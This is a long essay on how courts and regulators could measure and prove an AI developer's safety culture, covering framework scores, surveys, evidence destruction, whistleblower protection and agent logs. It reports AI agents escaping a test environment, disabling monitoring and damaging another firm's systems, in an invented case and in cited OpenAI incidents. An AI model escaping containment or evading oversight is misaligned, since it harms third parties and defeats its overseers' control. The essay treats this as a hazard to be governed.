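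The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its routine judgements about safety culture on inspection findings, not surveys. When something has gone wrong, such as operators skipping a test, inspectors ask what contributed to it most. If the answer is a recognised weakness in how people work, such as in making cautious decisions, following procedures or fixing known problems, they label the finding with that weakness. One label is little evidence of a wider problem, but several findings with the same label within a year suggest a pattern, and the Commission can then press the company to deal with it. At plants in serious trouble, it expects an independent assessment of the culture, with surveys and interviews, and sends its own team to check.

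The Commission strengthened this system after 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had scored well on the usual performance measures.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement on safety culture defines the term and lists nine traits of a good culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The statement sets out the Commission's expectations but is not binding. An inspector can penalise a plant for skipping a test, but not for lacking a questioning attitude. The policy covers hospitals that use radioactive material as well as reactor operators, and a single binding rule would have been hard to fit to all of them. The Commission also did not write the traits for inspectors to enforce. It chose not to make culture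 a legal requirement in itself, despite having decades of experience with the subject and resident inspectors at every plant.

The labelling method would suit a court better than a survey would, because every label refers to an event that a witness can describe. A claimant's lawyers could do something similar with the invented developer's records. If they listed every safety failure in the testing division over a year and found that launch dates contributed most to eight out of ten, they would have fairly good evidence of a practice. Someone other than their own expert would still need to agree with the labels, since deciding what contributed most to a failure takes judgement.

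### Scores for AI developers

Outsiders who rate AI developers have mostly had to work from published documents. The most detailed rating comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a definite commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

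Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These scores are low, but the researchers measured developers against an ideal that none has tried to meet in full. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 54 per cent.

One of the 65 criteria covers risk culture, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on it. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, because its framework describes building risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for promising regular training in information security. On a separate criterion, which covers whether staff can speak up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both scored 90 per cent for promising anonymous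 reporting.

Scores for safety frameworks don't show what happens inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer with strong practices will score badly if its document is thin, and that a developer will score well for good promises even if it breaks them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A score for NVIDIA's framework is evidence that NVIDIA wrote down a plan for safety drills, but a lawyer would need other evidence that it held any.

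The scores are more useful for following changes. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal bodies that oversaw risk decisions, while the new one mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note that such changes could reflect learning, or better practices that the company no longer describes. A lawyer could still reasonably ask executives under oath why they made the changes, and their answers might be much better evidence than the scores.

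Vague frameworks are also hard to score consistently. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that outsiders can't verify developers' commitments, because reasonable people may read a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" differently. It cites British government guidance under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. Much of the frameworks' current wording would not meet that standard of reliability.

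The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and again no company received more than a C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index's grade for governance and accountability comes closest to measuring culture. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and one of those covers whether staff feel able to report safety concerns. The evidence for that indicator comes from news reports, lawsuits and the behaviour of leaders. Such evidence can expose a gap between policy and practice. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against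 a former director who had written a critical book. But this kind of evidence works badly for companies that rarely make the news. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that.

The institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied. Management supplied the answers, so the survey does not make up for the lack of a staff survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

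The two sets of scores are not independent, which limits how far a lawyer could use one to support the other. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks section of its index, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Where the scores differ, it is hard to say which is right because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall.

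No outsider has published how an AI developer's staff answer a tested safety climate questionnaire, or how their answers vary between teams. Outsiders also have not measured how often teams drop safeguards before a launch, or what share of internal warnings managers close without action. The EU's Code of Practice may lead companies to run anonymous surveys, but it does not require them to publish the results.

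Nobody has tested whether any of these scores predicts harm, and with so few companies it would be difficult. Among twelve companies, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The best climate surveys correlate with injuries at only about 0.39, so a score that tracked safety equally well would probably not reach that threshold. Incident counts are also hard to compare, because a developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks.

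A better study would compare teams inside one large developer. With hundreds of teams, researchers would have enough data, and they could use the company's logs to identify which teams had skipped checks. Only the developer, or an outsider with very good access, could do this.

### From a score to a probability

Suppose that somebody does build a good survey. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 300 have a poor safety culture. The survey flags 80 per cent of those, which is 240 firms. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 700, which is 140. The probability that a flagged firm really has a poor culture is therefore

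$$\frac{240}{240 + 140} \approx 63\%$$

Of the 620 firms that the survey did not flag, 60 (about 10 per cent) have a poor safety culture. A clean result is stronger evidence for a defendant than a bad result is for a claimant, provided staff answered honestly.

The figure of 63 per cent depends heavily on how common poor culture is. If only 10 per cent of firms had one, just 31 per cent of the firms the same survey flagged would actually have a poor culture. Nobody knows the true share among AI developers, and it depends partly on how poor culture is defined. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (2024), a Korean survey of 5,512 workers, found that 34 per cent reported an unfavourable climate, defined as two or more safety issues. A different cut-off would have produced a different share.

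People usually take the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, to mean a probability above 50 per cent. On that reading, if there were no other evidence, 63 per cent would be enough to find that the firm's culture was poor. But courts are uneasy about deciding a case on a bare statistic, because it describes a class of firms and the defendant may be one of the 140. Judges refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a chance of error above one in three must fall well short of it. To reach 95 per cent, the survey would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2 per cent of sound firms.

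Even if a court were certain that a firm had a poor culture, it would still have to decide whether that culture caused the harm. Suppose that, in a given year, 10 per cent of firms with a poor culture have a serious incident, compared with 5 per cent of other firms. Of the 380 flagged firms, the 240 with a poor culture would have 24 incidents and the other 140 would have seven. With a good culture, those 240 firms would still have had about 12 incidents, so poor culture accounts for only 12 of the 31 incidents at flagged firms, or 39 per cent. A claimant relying on the score alone would therefore lose, even though poor culture doubles the risk.

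In this example, poor culture would have to multiply the risk by about 2.6 before it became the more likely explanation for an incident at a flagged firm. American judges have reasoned similarly about drugs and toxic chemicals, and some have asked claimants for studies showing that exposure more than doubled the risk. But the calculation assumes that culture causes the extra incidents, and firms with poor culture may also be short of money or do more dangerous work.

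Evidence about the particular incident can change these odds completely. If C's testimony and the monitoring logs linked the launch date to the damage, the jury would have little need to rely on averages.

### What a judge would ask of the expert

In an American court, a claimant would present scores like these through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must convince the judge that it has more likely than not met four conditions:

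- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment in December 2023 spelled out that burden of proof in the rule, because some judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's method for the jury to weigh. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it. California's state courts have their own rules, but their judges also exclude opinions that rest on speculation.

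A standard climate survey would do well on most of these questions, because researchers have tested such surveys for decades and published the results in peer-reviewed journals. Its weak point is the error rate. The 80 and 20 per cent in the example above are invented, and they would be hard to replace with real figures because there is no separate, agreed way to establish which firms have a poor culture. A careful expert could say that a team's climate score was in the lowest tenth of those researchers have recorded, which can be checked against published data. The expert would have less support for telling a jury that the company had an 80 per cent chance of having a bad culture.

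Framework scores would face tougher questioning. The defence would point out that, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then came third. It would also ask why one company's promise scored 25 per cent ("partially addressed") and another's 50 per cent ("moderately addressed"). Stelling and colleagues answer this fairly well by publishing the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so that others can check them. The Future of Life Institute also publishes its evidence, but it lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps the individual grades confidential, so an opponent could not find out how a grade came about. The institute's report also gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another, which would further weaken confidence in the grades.

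The fourth condition would be the hardest to meet, because it concerns the link between the method and the case. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the question is whether a culture led to the breach of a particular law. A general safety survey is weak evidence of that, and a framework score is even weaker. The judge might admit SaferAI's work to show that a company had weakened a specific promise, which jurors could check by reading the two versions, but exclude the percentage because jurors would probably give it too much weight.

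The outside firm's expert would be in the strongest position if the developer had run its own survey a few months before the escape. If C's team had scored far below the others on whether managers would delay a launch for safety, the expert could explain what the score meant and how closely the team's members agreed. The firm could then use the monitoring logs to show what the team did, and ask the developer's executives whether they had read the survey results.

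## What happens to the evidence when liability depends on it

If the developer in the invented case had surveyed its staff before the agents escaped, a low score for C's team would greatly help the outside firm's claim. Once courts accept such scores as evidence of fault, a company can protect itself by improving its culture, by raising the score without improving the culture, or by keeping bad facts off the record. Liability is meant to make companies improve their culture, but that is usually the slowest and most expensive option.

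The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control.

### Improving the score

Managers can raise a safety climate score without changing anything else. They can run the survey in a quiet month, or remind staff that a bad result could lose the company a lawsuit. A developer can raise a framework score like SaferAI's just by redrafting its framework, although in California it now risks a penalty if it doesn't do what the framework promises.

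In many fields of American law, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has "effective" compliance structures, such as codes of conduct and training. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed these fields in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) and found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. She wrote that they may largely serve a "window-dressing function". She argued that courts and agencies can't easily tell whether a programme works, so a company can get the legal benefit from a cheap one that doesn't. Hidden misconduct is hard to count, though, so the lack of evidence does not prove that every programme fails.

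*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), a study of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, supports her explanation. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated because it had a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy, without asking whether the procedure worked. They did this most when employees had little power and when the law required a ruling on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. A company's culture is just as hard to observe.

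Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that each structure a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. This hurt the employee almost as much as a finding, after scrutiny, that the structure was adequate. In one case, the employer's policy told a woman to report harassment first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The court still relied on the policy and ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

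Better behaviour by employers with formal policies may explain part of the pattern. But the pattern remained when Krieger and colleagues looked only at employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favour. An AI developer with a published safety framework, a safety committee and an anonymous hotline could expect some of the same deference.

Accident counts are no more reliable. In 2008 the psychologist Tahira Probst and two colleagues compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction site with the records of an insurance scheme that treated the site's workers. Contractors with a good safety climate had failed to log 47 per cent of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a poor climate had failed to log 81 per cent. At those rates, a firm with a poor climate and 100 injuries would log 19, while a similar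 firm with a good climate and 50 injuries would log about 27, so the more dangerous firm would look safer.

Paying people for low incident counts probably makes under-reporting worse, though direct evidence is limited. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts told the office that such rewards may discourage reporting, but it found little research that had tested this. Glenn Pransky and colleagues had earlier interviewed 98 packers at three plants whose managers wanted no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, while 30 per cent had lost time or had their duties restricted because of one. An AI developer that paid managers for having few escapes would risk the same under-reporting.

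The imaginary survey of 1,000 firms flagged 80 per cent of those with a poor culture. Suppose that, once liability depends on the result, firms with a poor culture learn to game the survey and halve their chance of being flagged, to 40 per cent. The share of firms with a clean score that have a poor culture would then rise from 10 per cent to 24 per cent (180 of 740).

| | Honest answers | Only poor firms game | All firms game |
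|---|---|---|---|
| Poor firms flagged | 240 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Sound firms flagged | 140 of 700 | 140 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Chance that a flagged firm has a poor culture | 63% | 46% | 63% |
| Chance that a firm with a clean score has a poor culture | 10% | 24% | 22% |

When firms game the survey, a clean score loses much of its value, which is awkward because it was the more informative result while staff answered honestly. A bad score drops below the civil standard of proof if only the poor firms game the survey, but keeps its old meaning if sound firms game it just as successfully.

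### Keeping bad facts off the record

Between 2023 and 2025, three American judges criticised Google's handling of evidence in cases about its market power. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that since 2008 Google had deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and that it continued to do so after formal notice to preserve evidence. Under a programme called Communicate with Care, Google also trained employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive issues. Google advised them to avoid phrases such as "market share" and metaphors about war or sport.

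Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law, in a case with few of the blunt messages that had helped defeat earlier defendants. He thought this was because Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email does not by itself create it. In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), the Justice Department alleged that Google had deliberately misused the privilege to hide business documents. Google's outside lawyers had at first withheld tens of thousands of records that they found, on review, were not privileged. According to Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust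 Litigation*, which summarises a later request for sanctions, chief executive Sundar Pichai admitted marking emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential.

These cases concerned competition, not safety. Some advice on careful writing is reasonable, since engineers who speculate about the law in emails can mislead a jury. But it becomes dangerous when staff stop describing hazards plainly. If Engineer B had learned to write "unexpected network activity" instead of "the model tried to get out", a busy manager would have been more likely to close the warning. Vague records can therefore make a company less safe as well as harder to sue.

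Deleting messages would also help a company under some theories of corporate knowledge. Diamantis and Perrier both make a company's knowledge depend partly on how easily it could have found a fact in its own records. If the developer's chats were deleted every 24 hours, nobody could have combined what A, B and C wrote a week apart, so the developer would have known less by that test. Perrier's index for the whole company would partly correct this, because persistently poor records would count against the board.

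### Choosing not to look

A company can also avoid damaging evidence by never gathering it. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that strict corporate liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees. Monitoring deters some wrongs but uncovers others, and the company then has to pay for wrongs that the government might never have found. If the added liability outweighs the benefit of deterrence, a profit-maximising company will monitor less.

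Suppose an AI developer's agents escape ten times a year, outsiders discover one escape in ten, and the developer pays $10 million in penalties for each discovered escape. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If it searches its logs thoroughly, it finds the common causes and halves the number of escapes to five. But the search leaves a record, so regulators now learn of three of the five, and the developer's penalties triple to $30 million even though its agents escape half as often.

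Arlen's argument applies only to some safety measures. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make a wrong harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely to be discovered and punished. Strict liability works well for prevention. A developer that must pay for every escape has good reason to seal its test environment, since doing so creates no evidence of past failures. The same developer has reason to examine its old logs less closely, because doing so could create such evidence.

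The argument also depends on outsiders not finding out on their own. A firm whose computers the agents damaged will probably notice, as Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. But if agents get out and harm nobody, often only the developer's own logs show this near miss. A claimant also needs evidence of near misses to prove that the developer knew of the danger and accepted it. So the developer has the strongest incentive not to look for the incidents it would learn most from.

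The standard reply is to make penalties fall sharply for companies that look for problems, report what they find and cooperate. In the example, the developer gains from the search only if the penalty for each reported escape falls below about $3.3 million, or lower still once the cost of the search is included. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, calculates that the discounts in the US Sentencing Guidelines are too small for this. The percentage discounts are smallest for large firms whose managers took part in the crime, and outsiders find those crimes hardest to detect. She also cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted about as long after the guidelines came into force as before.

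Since 1999, prosecutors have gone further than the guidelines, often declining to seek convictions of companies that police themselves and cooperate. Arlen, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, thinks negotiated settlements are probably the best way to offer this leniency.

A developer that paid nothing for reported escapes could run as many risky tests as it liked. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore charge even a company that had done everything right, setting the charge at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an escape does $1 million of damage and one in four comes to light, the charge would be $4 million, so that on average the developer pays for all the damage. A company that had neglected its duties would pay much more.

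Krawiec's objection applies to this scheme as well. If the discount depends on a good compliance programme, companies will buy programmes that look good. Giving the discount for acts that officials can check, such as reporting an escape within days and handing over the logs, is safer. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had tried instead to keep companies' environmental audits secret from courts through some form of audit privilege. Arlen and Kraakman judged that these laws also failed to give companies the right incentives.

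### Improving the culture

Legal pressure sometimes makes companies safer. California's workplace regulator randomly picks some employers in dangerous industries for inspection, so researchers can compare them fairly with employers it did not pick. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. They used workers' compensation claims, which employers find harder to suppress than entries in their own logs.

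The evidence that the threat of being sued improves safety is weaker than the evidence for inspections. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice law, most of which found no association between doctors' or hospitals' risk of liability and the quality of care. Insurance pays most malpractice awards, which may weaken the effect, so an AI developer facing a large uninsured penalty might respond more. But a jury's verdict about culture may leave a company unsure what to change, whereas inspectors tell an employer what is wrong and return to check.

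Even a conviction can fail to make a company safer. Pacific Gas and Electric was on probation for the San Bruno pipeline crimes when its equipment started the Camp Fire in November 2018. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. As the probation ended in 2022, the judge supervising it called the company "a continuing menace to California". The fire and the pipeline crimes involved different parts of the business, but the court had supervised the same company throughout.

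Arlen doubts that most companies yet have enough reason to change. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, she says she expects most of America's 100 largest corporations to be sending their staff strongly profit-oriented messages, because much profitable misconduct goes undetected by the authorities. If she is right, raising the chance of detection would do more to change companies than refining the definition of culture.

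### Measures that are expensive to fake

A court or regulator can make the evidence harder to game by choosing measures that a careless developer could satisfy only by behaving more carefully. Krieger and colleagues report a similar pattern in employment discrimination, where concrete hiring goals that employers must answer for have increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes have done little.

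Three measures would suit an AI developer. Each still has a cheap way round it, so each needs a check.

| Measure | How a developer could fake it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a warning to a fix | Close warnings without fixing anything | Outsiders retest a sample of closed warnings |
| How often managers overrule safety staff | Discourage formal objections | Confidential interviews with safety staff |
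| Use of the power to halt a run | Halt runs that don't matter | A record of what each halt cost in time and money |

Stopping an important training run costs money and annoys colleagues, so a developer is unlikely to do it just to impress a court. But a developer that never halts a run may be careful enough not to need to, or may be afraid to. The number of halted runs therefore means little unless it is compared with how often staff asked for a halt. How often a safety team is overruled is also hard to interpret, because a team that is never overruled may have great influence or may have learned to object only when it will win.

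The hypothetical developer would score well on how quickly it closes warnings, because its managers closed both without acting on them. An outsider who reviewed those two files would see the problem within an hour. Claimants usually get access to such files only after they sue, so a regulator or an independent auditor is better placed to check them.

Outside interviewers can learn things that figures don't show, especially if they choose whom to interview and meet people without a manager present. Employees will still worry about who reads the notes. If claimants can demand the notes, the company's lawyers will prepare staff beforehand, as Boeing's lawyers did before the expert panel's interviews. But the company can ignore the notes if nobody outside can ever see them.

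### Protecting people who report

Aviation deals with this conflict by giving up some evidence in exchange for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

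The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend them, so it handed the scheme to the space agency NASA in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty or suspension, and the regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

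A similar body for AI could have received an anonymous note from Engineer B about the model's attempt to leave its test environment, along with notes about similar attempts at other developers. These notes would not have helped the outside firm prove anything, since reports to such a body can't identify a company. But the firm would lose little, because the developer's logs and emails would still be available in a lawsuit. Aviation's protection mostly covers individuals, and extending it to companies would be riskier, since a developer could report an escape mainly to shield it from regulators.

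Whistleblowers who reveal their company's misconduct need protection from the company. California's SB 53 protects only some employees and covers only some risks, so ordinary employment law still matters. Contracts can also silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never done so and dropped the terms, but an employee with a lot of money at stake might reasonably have kept quiet. A law voiding such clauses, at least for safety concerns, seems one of the least burdensome ways to protect the evidence.

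Someone must also have time to read what whistleblowers send. Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that the US securities regulator, which pays rewards for useful tips, appeared to be receiving more complaints than it could process.

### When records are missing

If a company destroys evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing records would have hurt the company. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost emails and chats. Under that rule, a judge can let jurors make this assumption only if the company had a duty to keep the records because it expected a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and meant to deprive the other side of them.

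Judge James Donato found this kind of intent in Epic Games's case over Google's app store. He called a "permissive adverse inference instruction" a proportionate remedy. It allowed jurors to assume that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, but did not require them to. The jury found against Google in December 2023, and Judge McKeown (2025) wrote the appeal decision upholding the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*. Nobody knows how much the missing chats influenced the jurors.

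Mehta declined to impose sanctions in the search case because he could find Google liable without them, but he warned that the company "may not be so lucky in the next one". Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to impose sanctions in an April 2025 ruling on advertising technology, though she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules "may well be sanctionable" (Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*). Leaving deletions unpunished because enough evidence survived is sensible in a single case, but it gives other companies a reason to delete more thoroughly, which might leave too little evidence to prove either the wrong or the intent to hide it.

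Rule 37(e) also does not cover records that a company deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, or never made. The invented developer could lawfully have wiped its engineers' chats every night until the agents escaped. A statute could close much of this gap by requiring developers to keep certain records, such as test logs, warnings and decisions to remove a safeguard, for some years. A missing record would then be a breach in itself, and a court would not need to work out what the developer was trying to hide.

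California's case against OpenAI is in a state court, where the judge may consider any wilful suppression of evidence. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not expect litigation after the group of state attorneys general told it to keep its records. In a criminal trial, jurors should be much slower to treat missing records as proof of guilt. Prosecutors can instead charge a company with obstruction if it destroyed the records to impede an investigation.

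### Whether documentation protects a careful developer

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that keeping records helps a careful developer, although lawyers who advise clients to write less assume that records mostly hurt the company that keeps them. They rely on the rule that common practice is no excuse for carelessness. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, although few tugs had them, because radios were cheap compared with the cargo at risk. A developer that can show what it tested, which risks it weighed and why it went ahead is therefore better placed than one that can only say it did what others do.

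Kierans and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from older industries. They cite research, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which concluded that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. To prevent this, they recommend independent safety boards with the power to halt development.

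Honest safety records help a developer that followed up its warnings, because they show the warning, the investigation and the fix. They help less if the developer considered a safeguard, rejected it for decent reasons and then had an accident that the safeguard would have prevented. A memo recording that decision would prove that the developer had thought about the risk, but also that it knew about it, and jurors who know about the accident may find its reasons weak. For a careless developer, keeping honest records is worse than keeping none, unless the law penalises their absence.

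If careful developers kept full records and careless ones didn't, a thin file would itself be suspicious. Courts could encourage full records by treating a record, made at the time, of a reasoned decision as strong evidence of care, even if the decision turned out badly. But judges would need to read the records. If they accepted a safety file because it was long, they would repeat the mistake that Edelman and Krieger found in discrimination cases, and developers would soon pad their files.

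### Scores as a reason to look

A regulator can use a score to decide whom to inspect without treating it as proof. A developer with a low score would then face an inspection rather than a finding of fault, so it would have less reason to cheat. Some developers might still cheat, and inspectors who visited only low scorers would soon miss them. In the example where only poor firms game the survey, 180 of the 300 poor firms have clean scores. If inspectors also visited a randomly chosen tenth of the firms with clean scores, they would make 74 extra visits and find about 18 of those 180. More importantly, no firm could be sure that a good score would keep inspectors away.

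A legislature could support this by barring claimants from using a company's own staff survey to prove fault, while still letting them use the emails, logs and witnesses behind it. American law treats the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in much the same way. The outside firm could not use the low score for C's team to prove fault, but that score might never exist if the developer expected it to be used in court.

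Barring the survey from evidence completely would also protect executives who read an alarming result and did nothing. The protection could instead expire after, for example, six months, which would give the developer time to act on a bad result before a claimant could use it. Honest surveys would then be fairly safe to run, and a developer that ignored a bad result would have to explain why. Six months is arbitrary, and any deadline would encourage some companies to do just enough to meet it.

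### Logs of AI agents

AI agents work by issuing commands and writing text, which a developer can save automatically. A company where agents do much of the work can therefore have a record of what happened without anyone deciding to write it down. American courts generally treat hearsay as a statement made by a person, so machine-generated logs usually avoid a hearsay objection, although a lawyer must still show that they are authentic. Language models also make it practical for both claimants and the developer to search millions of pages for the few that matter.

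Developers can still easily thin out the record. They choose how long to keep logs, and because agents produce enormous amounts of text, they can cite storage costs as an innocent reason for deleting it. Google spent years training people to avoid certain words, but a developer could tell its agents to do so by adding one line to their instructions, though that line would be damaging evidence if a claimant found it. Agents may also interfere with the record themselves, as OpenAI's internal agents did when they disabled monitoring. Where that can happen, the developer needs to store logs where the agents can't reach them.

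Even a complete log records more about what the agents did than about why people let them. In the invented case, it would show the open internet connection, the model's earlier attempt to leave and the minute it got out. The command that switched off the monitors would probably appear under the name of someone in C's team. But the conversation in which a manager said the launch couldn't wait might have taken place in a corridor, and the firm would have to learn about it from C.
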